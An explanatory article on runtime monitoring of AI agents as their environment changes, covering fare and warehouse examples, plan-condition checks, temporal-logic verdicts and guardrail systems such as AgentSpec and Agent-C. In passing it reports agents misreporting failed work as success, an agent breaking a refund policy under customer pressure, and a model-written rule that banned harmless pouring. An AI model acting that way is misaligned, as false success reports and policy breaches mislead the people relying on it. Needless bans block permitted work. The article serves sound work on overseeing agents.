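# Runtime monitoring and interruption of AI agents when their environment changes

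## Why a running agent has to watch its surroundings

Runtime monitoring of an AI agent means checking, while the agent works, whether the facts its plan depends on still hold. When a check fails, an interrupt suspends the agent's current course of action or ends it early, and the agent may then look again, ask a person, slow down or stop.

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action and carries it out to complete a task. In many current agents, a language model chooses the actions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls (requests to outside programs, such as a flight search), keeps its context and can stop it. The world state is the set of facts outside the agent that its plan depends on, such as the contents of a database or the layout of a warehouse floor.

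### The agent loop and the frozen world

*ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, writes one round of the agent's loop as $O_t \times S_t \rightarrow A_{t+1}$, where $O_t$ is the observation at step $t$ (such as a user's message or a tool's output), $S_t$ is the agent's internal state, and $A_{t+1}$ is the action the language model produces from them. In practice the internal state is mostly text. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes an addition to this design, describes the usual template as a model run repeatedly over a growing log of past actions and observations. A fare read forty minutes ago looks the same in this log as one read a moment ago, unless the harness adds the time of reading.

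*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the agent loop. In the synchronous version, the environment stays frozen while the model reasons, then moves to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. This formula depends only on the old state and the agent's action, so it has no term for a change that happens between the observation and the action. In the real-time version, the environment moves on at a fixed interval $\Delta$ whether or not the model has finished, and applies an empty action if none is ready. If $\Delta$ is long enough for the model always to finish, the two loops behave identically. Much coding work is roughly like this, because files tend to stay as they are until the agent edits them.

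Classical planning programs assume that all change comes from the planner's own actions, for example that nobody else will take the car and empty its tank. Pryor and Collins described this assumption in the 1990s in *Planning for Contingencies*. Their own planner, Cassandra, could handle unknown starting conditions and uncertain outcomes but not exogenous events, which *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) defines as events that behave like actions but that the agent does not trigger. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) still includes the assumption in its definition of classical planning, and Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, find it implicit in today's long agent workflows.

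Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model to play versions of Frogger and Snake that waited for each move. When the games stopped waiting, the model lost at least 97% of its reward at the fastest setting. Training on real-time play recovered much of the lost reward. Giving the model new observations while it reasoned, instead of after each action, then raised its score on familiar Snake tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 when the game advanced every 200 tokens of reasoning. When the game advanced every 100 tokens, the score rose only from 0.54 to 0.57 because the model had no time left to use the new information.

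A four-billion-parameter model playing arcade games is weak evidence about larger systems, and *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that current models can already react to new stimuli without special training. However, they do so inside a framework that delivers the updates, so something outside the model must still supply the new information.

### A fare and an aisle

The first of two invented examples is an agent that books travel. An employee needs a flight for no more than 450 euros. The agent finds a seat at 412 euros and, as its rules require, asks a manager to approve it. The manager approves it twenty minutes later, but by then the fare has risen to 468 euros, and the approval in the agent's log is for a price that is no longer available.

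This can happen well before an ordinary flight offer expires. Duffel sells flights through a programming interface (an API), and its *Offers* documentation gives a typical offer life of up to 30 minutes, with the exact end in a field named `expires_at`. The price can change sooner. Duffel's *A new order creation error code* describes airlines that refuse an order because the fare has changed since the buyer last retrieved it. The suggested remedy is to fetch the offer again and retry with the new total. That remedy is risky for an agent because a harness that treats `price_changed` as a technical fault and retries automatically will buy a ticket above both the approved price and the ceiling.

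*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 227 tool-use tasks in which the environment changes partway through. The paper introduces it with the example of a changing fare. The best model tested, Claude 4.6 Opus, completed 35.39% of the tasks. This score doesn't measure how often the model missed a change, because the tasks also require replanning, and in some the only correct answer is to report that no solution exists. The researchers also ran four models on versions of the tasks without the changes, and all four did better.

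The other agent is a robot cart that carries loads through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. Its planning program chose a route down an aisle that its scanner had shown to be empty. When the cart is halfway along the aisle, a worker steps out from between two racks, eight metres ahead.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *RT-Safe*. They had eight vision-language models (language models that also take images) steer a robot through simulated city streets, once with the simulation paused while the model reasoned and once with it still running. In the densest scenes, the models reached their destination about equally often, 91.3% of the time with the simulation paused and 94.1% with it running. But collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per episode, and about 84% of those in the running simulation happened while a model was still computing its next move. The prompts differed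 between the two settings, and a real pedestrian might well walk around a robot that has stopped to compute, so the twelvefold rise doesn't predict what would happen in a warehouse. Still, a test that paused the simulation and counted only arrivals would have missed nearly all of these collisions.

### The four parts of a runtime check

The component that catches such changes is a monitor, a process that compares observations with a stated condition while the agent runs and reports the result. A complete runtime check has four parts:

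- The **observation** is a reading of the world, such as a database query or a laser scan.
- The **condition** is a statement about the world or its history that the monitor can evaluate.
- The **trigger** is the rule that turns the monitor's results into a signal.
- The **response** is the change in behaviour that the signal brings about.

When the manager's approval arrives, the travel agent's harness fetches the offer again. The observation is a fare of 468 euros, so the condition "the current fare is no higher than the fare the manager approved" is now false. One false result is enough for the trigger because the figure comes from the seller's own system. The response blocks the purchase, writes the new fare into the agent's log and sends the agent back to search for another flight.

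In the aisle, the cart's scanner detects a cluster of points eight metres ahead. The monitor checks that nothing that could be a person is in the cart's path within ten metres, so the scan fails the check. Dust or a reflection can spoil a single scan, so the designer may require two failures in a row before the cart responds, even though this adds a delay. The cart then brakes before its planner looks for another route.

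A monitor also needs a way to report that the evidence is inconclusive. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), lecture notes on the branch of computer science that studies such monitors, gives them three verdicts: true, false and unknown. If the fare request fails or a pallet blocks the scanner, the monitor can't determine whether the condition is met. A trigger that fires only on "false" would then let the purchase go through or leave the cart moving.

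Several of these parts appear in working tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for rules that constrain agents as they run. A rule for a vehicle can start from the event `pedestrian_detected`, check whether an obstacle is within a given distance, and enforce a stop. In that paper, "trigger" means the event that starts the check, whereas here it means the rule that acts on the check's result.

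### Where the reaction time goes

A correct check can still come too late. The total reaction time is the sum of four delays:

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{delivery}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

| Delay | From … to … | Travel agent | Cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | the change to the monitor's report | up to the gap between two fare requests, plus the request itself | one or two scans and their processing |
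| Delivery | the report to its arrival where the decision happens | often the rest of the current model or tool call | a message between onboard computers |
| Decision | arrival to a chosen response | seconds for a model, perhaps hours for a manager | milliseconds for a fixed rule, seconds for a model |
| Response | the choice to its full effect | a blocked request | braking until the cart stands still |

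A notice that arrives during a model call may not reach the agent until the next round, as in the harness that Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built for *Gaia2*.

The check prevents the harm only if $T_{\text{total}}$ is shorter than the time left before the harm occurs. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart reaches the worker in about 5.3 seconds. In the *RT-Safe* experiments of Xu and colleagues, Anthropic's model Fable took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium reasoning effort and 51.9 seconds at a higher setting, which increased progress per decision from 1.69 to 1.88 metres. If Fable controlled the brake, the cart would reach the worker before the model finished deciding. Wang and colleagues found that the overhead of their fixed rules was on the order of milliseconds, which is a strong reason to have a simple rule stop the wheels and let the model plan what comes next. The same 5.8-second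 delay would hardly matter for the fare. Later sections examine these delays separately because a method that shortens one often has no effect on another.

### Monitoring the world and monitoring the agent

Testing before deployment can show how an agent responds when its environment changes. Duffel's *Test your integration* gives developers a practice route, Heathrow to Stansted, on which the offer price always differs from the search price. A developer can use it to confirm that a travel-booking agent stops when the fare changes, but no such test can show whether a real fare will change while a purchase awaits approval. Logs come too late to stop that purchase, though they may support a refund claim. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) notes that the same monitor can check either a current execution or a stored one. To prevent anything, the monitor has to run during the execution and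 affect it, which the taxonomy in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) calls an active reaction.

Monitoring the world is different from monitoring the agent's own conduct. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* concerns conduct. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or calls in a person. An attempt to pay a stranger is something the agent does, whereas a fare can rise while the agent does nothing.

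The line between monitoring an agent's conduct and monitoring the world looks less clear when the agent misbehaves because the world has changed. Suppose the booking service renames a field in its API overnight. The travel agent sends its usual request, receives an error, and repeats the request eleven times. A counter that fires after three identical failures would catch this, but it would also fire if the network were down or the agent had mistyped a date. It therefore monitors conduct, even though the cause lies outside the agent. A monitor that compares the service's current interface with yesterday's would fire before the agent had sent anything, so it monitors the world. The two differ in whether the condition they test is about the agent or the world, though both may use the same error messages.

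The counter can end the waste, but it cannot identify the cause, and models often misidentify it. Hui and colleagues found that models repeated the same calls after a change and mistook a policy lockout for an error in their own parameters. A useful response to the counter would therefore make the agent read the service's current state before trying anything else.

An interface can change without producing an error message. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models a calendar, a task list and a mail client, let them complete a task, and then changed one detail of the interface. The services accepted outdated requests with the usual reply and ignored what they could not use, so a meeting might go into the calendar without its participants. With complete documentation available, agents new to the task succeeded in 88–100% of cases, while agents with experience of the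 old version succeeded in 26–49%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent reported success.

A counter of repeated failures would have found nothing here, because the services reported no failures. Reading the stored result back after writing worked, but it took more than twice as many model calls. Xu and colleagues deliberately designed their services not to report failures, but they also cite a test in which four of five production API endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter.

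### Digital and physical state

The fare is digital state and the worker's position is physical state. One difference is how exactly each can be known. The harness can read the fare to the cent from a stored record, but the cart has to estimate the worker's position from laser returns that carry some error.

The purchasing agent and the cart also differ in when the danger arises. If the harness blocks the purchase call, the purchase does not happen. The danger comes before the call, because the fare can change between the agent's last reading and its order, which programmers call a check-to-action race. With the cart, the danger continues after the controller issues the stop command, because the cart is still rolling and the worker is still walking.

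Each flight offer from Duffel includes the conditions for changes and refunds, including any fee, so the travel agent can often find out before buying what a mistake would cost. There are no such terms for undoing an injury to the worker. But digital actions can also be hard to undo. Partnership on AI lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible.

Many states combine a digital record with a physical condition, and the two may not match. Suppose the cart's route passes through a door with an electronic lock, and the lock's API returns "locked". The bolt may have jammed halfway, or the lock may have lost its connection an hour ago, leaving the record out of date. A reply of "success" to an unlock command may mean only that a server has accepted the command. If the cart's safety depends on the door, the monitor needs a reading from closer to the door, such as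 from a contact sensor in the frame, though that sensor can also fail. Similarly, a stock database can return a clear count for one shelf when the boxes are on another.

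## Choosing which conditions to watch

Before it buys a ticket, the travel agent could check anything from the fare to the weather at the destination. Checking everything would be slow and expensive, and most of it would have no bearing on the trip. The plan itself provides a shorter list, because each step depends on a small number of facts:

- A **precondition** must hold when a step starts. The fare must be within the manager's approval when the agent sends the order.
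- An **invariant** must hold for as long as a step lasts. The aisle must stay clear the whole time the cart is driving down it.
- A **protected result** comes from an earlier step, and a later step still needs it. If the agent books a hotel for the night a flight arrives, the flight must not move to another day.

### Triangle tables

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute found a systematic way to extract these facts for Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Its planning program, STRIPS, described every action by its preconditions and by the facts it adds and deletes. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) presented an early version, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added the triangle table, the storage format that PLANEX came to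 use.

In their example, the robot is in room 1 and must fetch a box from room 2. The plan is to go through the door and push the box back. The table has a row for each step and one for the goal, and its columns show where each needed fact comes from:

| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to room 2 | robot in room 1; door joins the rooms | | |
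| Step 2: push the box to room 1 | box in room 2; door joins the rooms | robot in room 2 | |
| Goal | the object is a box | | box in room 1 |

The full table also contains side effects, such as the robot ending up in room 1. STRIPS marks only the facts it used to prove a precondition or the goal, and PLANEX checks only those.

To find out whether the plan can continue from step $i$, PLANEX looks at a rectangle of the table called the kernel:

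$$K_i = \{\text{marked facts in row } r \text{ and column } c : r \ge i,\ c < i\}$$

Here column 0 holds the facts that were true at the start. The kernel for step 2 therefore contains "robot in room 2", "box in room 2", "door joins the rooms" and "the object is a box". If all of these are true, the rest of the plan should work, because the remaining steps will produce anything else that a later step needs.

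PLANEX checks the kernels backwards from the goal, carries out the step for the first true one, then checks again. If someone has already pushed the box into room 1, the goal's kernel is true and the robot stops. If the robot fails to get through the door, only the kernel for step 1 is true, so it tries again. If the box is now in room 3, which has no door to room 1, no kernel is true and STRIPS has to make a new plan. PLANEX can also fill in a step differently, so if a door is locked, it may find a way through another room without calling STRIPS.

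Fikes and his co-authors considered making a new plan after every step, but rejected this as too slow. STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes to plan from scratch on four of their test problems and couldn't solve the fifth. A language model can now draft a new plan in seconds, which weakens that objection. But replanning doesn't help if the agent relies on an outdated fare, so it still has to know which facts to check again.

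PLANEX had two weaknesses that matter for a running agent. It compared each kernel with the robot's internal model, which contained about 160 statements in a typical experiment. If someone removed a box and no sensor detected the change, the model still listed the box as being in room 2. PLANEX also checked conditions only between actions, so it could not monitor an invariant while the robot was moving.

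### The reasons behind a plan

A plan can stop being the best choice while it is still feasible. Suppose a planner sends a helicopter to Pittsburgh because Washington has fog. The plan fails if fog reaches Pittsburgh too. It still works if the fog in Washington clears, but the planner's reason for choosing Pittsburgh no longer applies.

In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) built monitors for both cases into a planner called Prodigy. Plan-based monitors watch the facts that the current plan relies on, and alternative-based monitors watch the facts that led the planner to reject other options. Prodigy creates both while it plans, since it already has to look up these facts to make its decisions.

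The monitors cover preconditions that the planner could bring about itself, conditions it can't control (such as the weather), and conditions that apply to a whole set of objects. If the plan requires every package in Pittsburgh to be on a truck, the monitor watches for packages joining or leaving that set. Depending on the change, the planner can add steps (a new package has arrived), cut steps (someone else has already done the work), or switch to an alternative it had set aside.

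Veloso and colleagues tested this on artificial problems with solutions of up to 30 steps. When a shortcut appeared during planning, the planner with monitors used it and finished sooner, though it saved less time if the shortcut appeared late. In a variant, a fact the plan needed became false and the planner could not restore it. The planner with monitors switched to a working alternative, while the one without them produced a plan that would have failed.

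The researchers called these experiments preliminary and chose the changes themselves. All the changes happened during planning, before the agent had carried out any of the plan. A travel agent that switches to a better flight after paying for the first one may owe a cancellation fee, and the experiments included no such penalty. The number of monitors also grows with every alternative the planner considers. Sensing added little overhead in these small problems, but the researchers expected it could become a burden in larger ones.

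### Monitors for a three-step booking

Suppose the employee has a meeting in Lisbon at 9:00 on 12 May. The agent plans to buy a flight that arrives the evening before, reserve a hotel room for that night, and book a car from the airport to the hotel. It has chosen a flight with one change because the direct flight is sold out. The plan and the reasons behind it give six monitors:

| Condition | Why it matters | When to watch it |
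|---|---|---|
| The current fare is no higher than the approved fare | precondition of buying the flight | immediately before the order |
| The direct flight is still sold out | reason for choosing the other flight | until the purchase |
| The airline is still holding the seat | invariant of the payment step | while the payment goes through |
| The flight still arrives on the evening of 11 May | result that the hotel and car bookings need | from purchase to landing |
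| The hotel reservation still stands at the same address | result that the car booking needs | from reservation to check-in |
| The meeting is still in Lisbon at 9:00 on 12 May | purpose of the trip | throughout |

The meeting would be easy to forget because none of the three bookings uses the calendar entry directly. In a triangle table, the meeting would be in the bottom left cell, which belongs to every kernel, so PLANEX would check it at every step.

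The times in the last column matter as much as the conditions. Once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, a lower fare is of no use. A condition can also be false for a while without doing harm. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the driver won't reach for several hours. The paper also criticises replanning at the first sign of trouble, because that approach ignores the resources that monitoring uses.

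### Verdicts on an unfinished record

Some conditions are about a sequence of events, such as "the agent never pays before the manager approves". Runtime verification expresses them as temporal formulas, which are logical statements about what happens over time. The monitor has to judge such a formula during the run, using only the events so far.

The earlier examples of an "unknown" verdict involved missing evidence, such as a failed fare request. But a monitor that has seen every event may still have to answer "unknown", because later events can settle the matter either way. For a finite record $u$ and a formula $\varphi$, the verdict is:

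$$V(u,\varphi)=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ \text{false} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the agent pays without approval, the formula about payment becomes permanently false. An unanswered request doesn't permanently violate "every request is eventually answered", because the answer may still come. This condition is written $\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{answer})$, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment".

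A monitor checking the formula "every request is eventually answered" will report "unknown" forever, because no finite record can prove or refute it. A request that has gone unanswered for a year could still be answered tomorrow. Even if every request so far has been answered, the next one might never be. Researchers call a formula monitorable if, after any finite record, some further events could still settle it, so this formula is not monitorable.

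Adding a time limit to a condition can let a monitor detect when the condition is false. If the condition is "every request is answered within three minutes", a request made at 10:00 with no answer by 10:03 makes it false. The monitor still can't establish that the condition is true during an open-ended run, because a later request could miss the limit. But deciding when to interrupt an agent mostly requires knowing when the condition is false.

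The monitor also needs a clock, because it has to detect that no message has arrived by 10:03. If it runs only when a message arrives, it will miss that deadline.

### How far a condition is from failing

For quantities such as a price or a distance, a monitor can also report by how much a condition holds or fails. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous signals, gives each condition a signed margin $\rho$. For an upper limit $c$ on a quantity $x$, the margin at time $t$ is:

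$$\rho(x \le c,\ t) = c - x(t)$$

A positive margin means the condition holds, and a negative one means it fails. With the ceiling of 450 euros, a fare of 412 has a margin of +38 and a fare of 468 has a margin of −18. The new fare has a margin of −56 against the 412 euros that the manager approved. For a lower limit, the margin is the measured value minus the limit, so a worker eight metres from a cart that needs ten metres of clear path gives a margin of −2 metres.

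Margins combine by simple rules. If two conditions must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of the two. If a condition must hold throughout a period, its margin is the smallest value in that period:

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\ t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\ t')$$

For "or" and "at some point", the larger or largest value counts instead.

Suppose a condition requires the nearest obstacle to be at least 10 metres away, and three scans put it at 14, 12 and 10.5 metres. The condition has held each time, but the smallest margin is only half a metre. If the scanner can be wrong by 0.6 metres, the obstacle may already be too close, and a monitor that reports only "true" or "false" would not show this. Margins for different conditions can be combined only if their units are comparable. For example, nobody can say whether 38 euros or 4 minutes is the smaller margin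 until someone decides how many euros a minute is worth.

### AgentSpec

AgentSpec, the rule language from Wang and colleagues, applies conditions of this general kind to agents that run on language models. Each rule has a triggering event, a set of predicates (tests that return true or false) and one or more enforcement actions. A rule for the fare could look like this:

```
rule @recheck_fare
trigger
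  buy_flight
check
  !fare_within_approval
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

When the model proposes to buy the flight, AgentSpec intercepts the action before it runs. The predicate `fare_within_approval` fetches the current fare, 468 euros, and returns false because the approval was for 412. The exclamation mark means "not", so the check is true and the rule applies. AgentSpec then asks the user, and the purchase goes ahead if the user agrees. Otherwise, the run ends.

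Formally, a rule is a triple $r = (\eta_r, \mathcal{P}_r, \mathcal{E}_r)$ of event, predicates and enforcements. When $\eta_r$ occurs, AgentSpec evaluates each predicate on the user's instruction $u$ and the record $\tau_i$ of the run so far. The rule is violated if all of them are true, so the predicates describe the dangerous case. AgentSpec can then ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model that it has violated a rule and let it plan a correction. For the fare, the last option would send the agent back to look for another flight.

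An AgentSpec rule can be triggered by an action, the end of the task or a change in the state that the agent has built from its observations. If the fare rises during the agent's twenty-minute wait for its manager, AgentSpec detects no change of state. The rule above works only because its predicate gets the current fare from the airline. If it read the fare from the agent's log, it would compare 412 with 412 and allow the purchase.

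AgentSpec's predicates also have no "unknown" verdict, so the programmer has to decide whether a predicate returns true or false when a fare request fails. Returning false from `fare_within_approval` leads to a question for the user, whereas returning false from a predicate named `fare_above_approval` would let the purchase through.

Wang and his co-authors tested the language on three kinds of agent. The first was a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. The paper claims over 90%, which matches these counts if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. Most of the remaining misses came from one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 attempts. People inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 through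 as harmless.

With the rules, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories. Without them, it completed as many as 79% of the tasks that involved breaking and dropping things. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the traffic laws every time.

People wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests contained. These scores therefore show that AgentSpec reliably stops what its rules describe, but not how well rules work against risks their writers had not seen.

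In a further experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules. They caught 87% of risky programs that had not been among the model's examples and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the paper gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But it describes the first figure as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would be recall, so it's hard to know what either number means.

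The model's mistakes are more informative. Some of its rules covered only the sensitive files named in its examples. Another banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a plant. A third made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the car's following and stopping distances.

On average, AgentSpec took 1.42 milliseconds to read a rule and up to 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate the predicates. The fare rule would take longer, because it has to wait for the airline's reply.

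### Conditions on the order of actions

AgentSpec's predicates are ordinary Python functions that receive the record of the run, so a programmer can write them to check earlier events. However, the language itself has no way to express that one action must come before another.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system built around such conditions. A developer can require that, before the agent opens an order, it has successfully identified the customer and that customer owns the order. Rules can also depend on the current state of a tool. For example, a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card, and Agent-C reads the payment record to check this.

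Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas. When the model proposes a tool call, a solver checks whether adding the call to the record would break the rules. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call. With open models it can go back to an earlier point in the text, but with commercial models it has to prompt again from the start.

Agent-C can also require something to happen later, for example that the agent closes every file it opens. While the session continues, the agent could still close the file, so the verdict is "unknown". When the model tries to finish, Agent-C treats the record as complete and checks for unmet requirements. This makes an "eventually" condition decidable, but the verdict may come hours after closing the file would have been useful.

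The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies in 77.4% of cases without Agent-C and 100% with it, while its task completion rate rose from 71.8% to 75.2%. A system that blocks every violation of its written rules should produce perfect compliance. The rise in completed tasks is more interesting, since guardrails often hinder agents from finishing their work. On open models, average compliance was 38% without guardrails, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C, but the AgentSpec figure comes from the developers of Agent-C, a competing system.

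*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems (2025)* presents a lighter tool, Oroboro, with notation adapted from computer chip testing. Its expressions describe short sequences of tool calls. In a demonstration with three cooperating agents, one expression required a transfer to the greeting agent to be followed by a greeting and then a transfer back. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, Oroboro found no errors in ten runs. With a small Llama model in two of the roles, it found errors in three of ten runs, mainly because control didn't return to the right agent.

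Ten runs of one short script can show only that the tool works. An Oroboro expression succeeds or fails after a limited number of events, which avoids an endless "unknown" as long as events continue. In this experiment, an event was a tool call, so if the greeting agent had stopped making calls, Oroboro would have reported nothing. A limit of two calls therefore cannot replace a limit of three minutes.

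### Formal rules and plain language

All these systems require someone to write the conditions in a formal language. Writing "refunds must go to the original payment method" in the agent's instructions is much easier, but the agent may not obey. When Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 this instruction, it still tried to send a refund to a different account after a simulated customer insisted.

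A separate model can check the agent against a policy in plain language, but it can misread the policy too. DynaGuard, one such guardrail, let an agent reveal a customer's order before identifying the customer. In the same tests on open models, it raised average compliance to 74%. An agent using one of these models completed 10% of the retail tasks with DynaGuard and 26% with no guardrail. These figures also come from the Agent-C team, but the error with the customer's order shows a real difficulty. The policy required the agent to identify the customer first, and the checking model had to work out that sequence from the text each time.

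Conditions written in plain language also leave decisions unstated. "Tell me if the fare drops a lot" doesn't specify how large the drop must be or which fare to compare it with. *SentinelBench* similarly separates absolute criteria from relative ones. Writing a formal condition requires making these decisions in advance.

Many important conditions, however, have no obvious formula. A client's email might say, "Could we make it the week after?" Comparing tool calls won't reveal that this moves the meeting, and the Oroboro paper acknowledges that its expressions can't handle errors that depend on the meaning of a text. A language model has to read the message. The harness can still keep the model's task narrow by using a formal trigger, such as a new email from the client, and asking the model only whether the date has changed.

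For conditions on amounts, dates and the order of actions, it is probably best to have a model translate the plain sentence into a formal rule once. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can do this for Agent-C. A person should then review the rule, because translations can be badly wrong, as when o1 banned all pouring. A mistake in a written rule is at least visible and consistent from one check to the next.

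### Changes that nobody listed

Nobody can list every change that might matter, and deriving the list from a plan doesn't solve this problem. STRIPS could mark only facts that appeared in its descriptions of actions, so if those descriptions never mentioned the robot's battery, no kernel would include it.

The list doesn't need to include every possible cause. A strike, a storm or a bankrupt airline can all lead to the employee's flight being cancelled, and the single condition "the flight still arrives on the evening of 11 May" covers all three. However, news of a strike may come days before the airline changes the booking, so it can be worth watching a few likely causes as well.

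Writing conditions about sets instead of named objects also helps. Veloso and colleagues describe a military plan that must make a river impassable by destroying every crossing. Their monitor watches for any new crossing, including ones missing from the planner's information. The cart's monitor similarly checks for anything that could be a person, so it doesn't need a list of the workers on shift.

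Another option is to list what is allowed. AgentSpec's handwritten rule on pouring lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring onto anything else, so it protects a laptop without having to list it. The rule prevented 96 of the risky scenarios in the tests. o1 listed sensitive files instead, and its rule failed when a file was missing from the list. The drawback of listing permitted cases is that the rule also stops harmless actions that nobody thought to permit, and each of these stops takes some of the user's time.

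An agent can also compare what it observes with what it expected. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) describes agents that look for events that could explain any difference between the two, and may then set themselves a new goal. If the travel agent orders one ticket and the confirmation lists two passengers, it can notice the error without a rule about duplicate passengers, as long as it reads the confirmation. This method also misses changes that affect nothing the agent observes.

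## Polling, notifications and how a signal reaches a working agent

A monitor can test a condition only against the readings it gets. It can fetch them at chosen times (polling), or the environment can send a message when something changes (a notification). Either way, the result has to reach the agent, which may be in the middle of a long model call or waiting for another program to reply.

### How often to check

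Suppose the client in Lisbon has not yet confirmed the meeting by email, and the travel agent must not buy anything until the client does. Each inbox check costs money, but if the agent rarely checks, the email may go unread for hours while hotel prices rise.

Let $W$ be the expected wait for the email, $T$ the interval between checks, $c$ the cost of one check and $d$ the cost of each minute of delay. The agent makes about $W/T$ checks. If the email is equally likely to arrive at any moment between two checks, it waits $T/2$ on average before the agent finds it. The expected total cost is therefore:

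$$C(T) = \frac{cW}{T} + \frac{dT}{2}$$

The cost is lowest where the derivative, $-cW/T^2 + d/2$, equals zero. This gives the best interval:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2cW}{d}}$$

If the reply should take about a day ($W$ = 1,440 minutes), a check costs $0.02 and a minute of delay costs $0.01, the best interval between checks is $T^* = \sqrt{5{,}760}$, or about 76 minutes. The agent makes about 19 checks for $0.38, and the average delay of 38 minutes costs another $0.38. Checking every minute would cost $28.80 and reduce the cost of delay by less than $0.38.

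The exact interval matters little. Doubling or halving it raises the total cost by only 25%, from $0.76 to $0.95. Because $T^*$ depends on the square root of $W$, misjudging $W$ by a factor of four also raises the total by 25%. Making each check cheaper has a larger effect. If ordinary code can detect a new email for $0.0002, without a model, the best interval falls to under eight minutes and the total cost to about 8 cents.

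The formula assumes that every check is correct and uses the same amount of compute, that the change lasts until the next check, and that each minute of delay does as much harm as the one before. These assumptions often fail. If the agent keeps a record of every check in its context, later checks use more compute because the model has more to read. If a sale fare lasts only 20 minutes, an agent that checks every 76 minutes has a 26% chance of seeing it.

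The formula is also wrong for the warehouse cart, which has only seconds to stop before it reaches the worker. The designer has to plan for the longest possible delay, a full interval plus the time the check takes, instead of the average.

### Notifications

A notification avoids most of this delay. Google's *Push Notifications* explains how a program can ask Gmail to watch a mailbox, or only certain labels within it. When something changes, Gmail sends a message containing the email address and a history number. The message typically arrives within a few seconds, and the program then requests all changes since the last history number it stored.

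Sometimes a signal never reaches the agent. Gmail sends at most one notification per second for each user and drops the rest, and Google warns that it may delay or drop others in extreme situations. Filters can also hide a change. If the travel agent's harness watches only the inbox, a client's email that lands in the spam folder won't trigger a notification.

Other messages arrive twice or in the wrong order. Fourthwall's *Webhook ordering guarantees, delivery constraints, and best practices*, a guide for developers who connect software to its online shops, warns that the notice that an order was updated may arrive before the notice that it was created. It also tells developers to expect duplicates, which they can recognise by the event's identifier. A harness that buys a ticket whenever it receives an approval would buy two if the manager's approval arrived twice.

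The harness can avoid much of this trouble by treating a notification only as a signal to check the current state. The payment company Stripe recommends "thin" events, which identify the object that changed and leave the receiver to fetch its latest version. If two fare notices arrive in the wrong order, the harness still gets the current fare. Stripe also tells receivers to acknowledge an event before doing any slow work, so the harness shouldn't make the sender wait while a language model processes the event.

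Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, uses the same approach. The signal that starts a controller carries no state, as Kubebuilder's *what is a controller* explains, so the controller reads the current state and compares it with the desired one. If ten copies of a program should be running and none are, it starts ten. A controller that misses a signal still reads the current state the next time it runs.

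Something still has to trigger the agent to check for changes, and a broken notification channel looks the same to the receiver as one with no new events. Google therefore suggests that programs request the changes themselves after a period without notifications, and Fourthwall recommends regular jobs that fetch the data again. These checks also catch events missed because the receiver failed, such as when a harness crashes after acknowledging an event.

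The polling formula also gives the best interval between full checks. If a share $p$ of notifications goes missing, the polling delay matters only for those, so the best interval becomes $\sqrt{2cW/(pd)}$. With a loss rate of 1%, the 76 minutes from the earlier example grow to almost 13 hours. But this assumes that each message has the same small chance of going missing. A wrong filter can block every message of a certain kind, and the agent then learns of those changes only at the next full check, up to almost 13 hours later.

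### Agents that know how to wait

Many websites offer no notifications, so an agent that watches them has to poll. Agents tend to poll badly. According to Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, an agent waiting for an email or a price drop may give up after a few attempts, or check so often that it fills its context.

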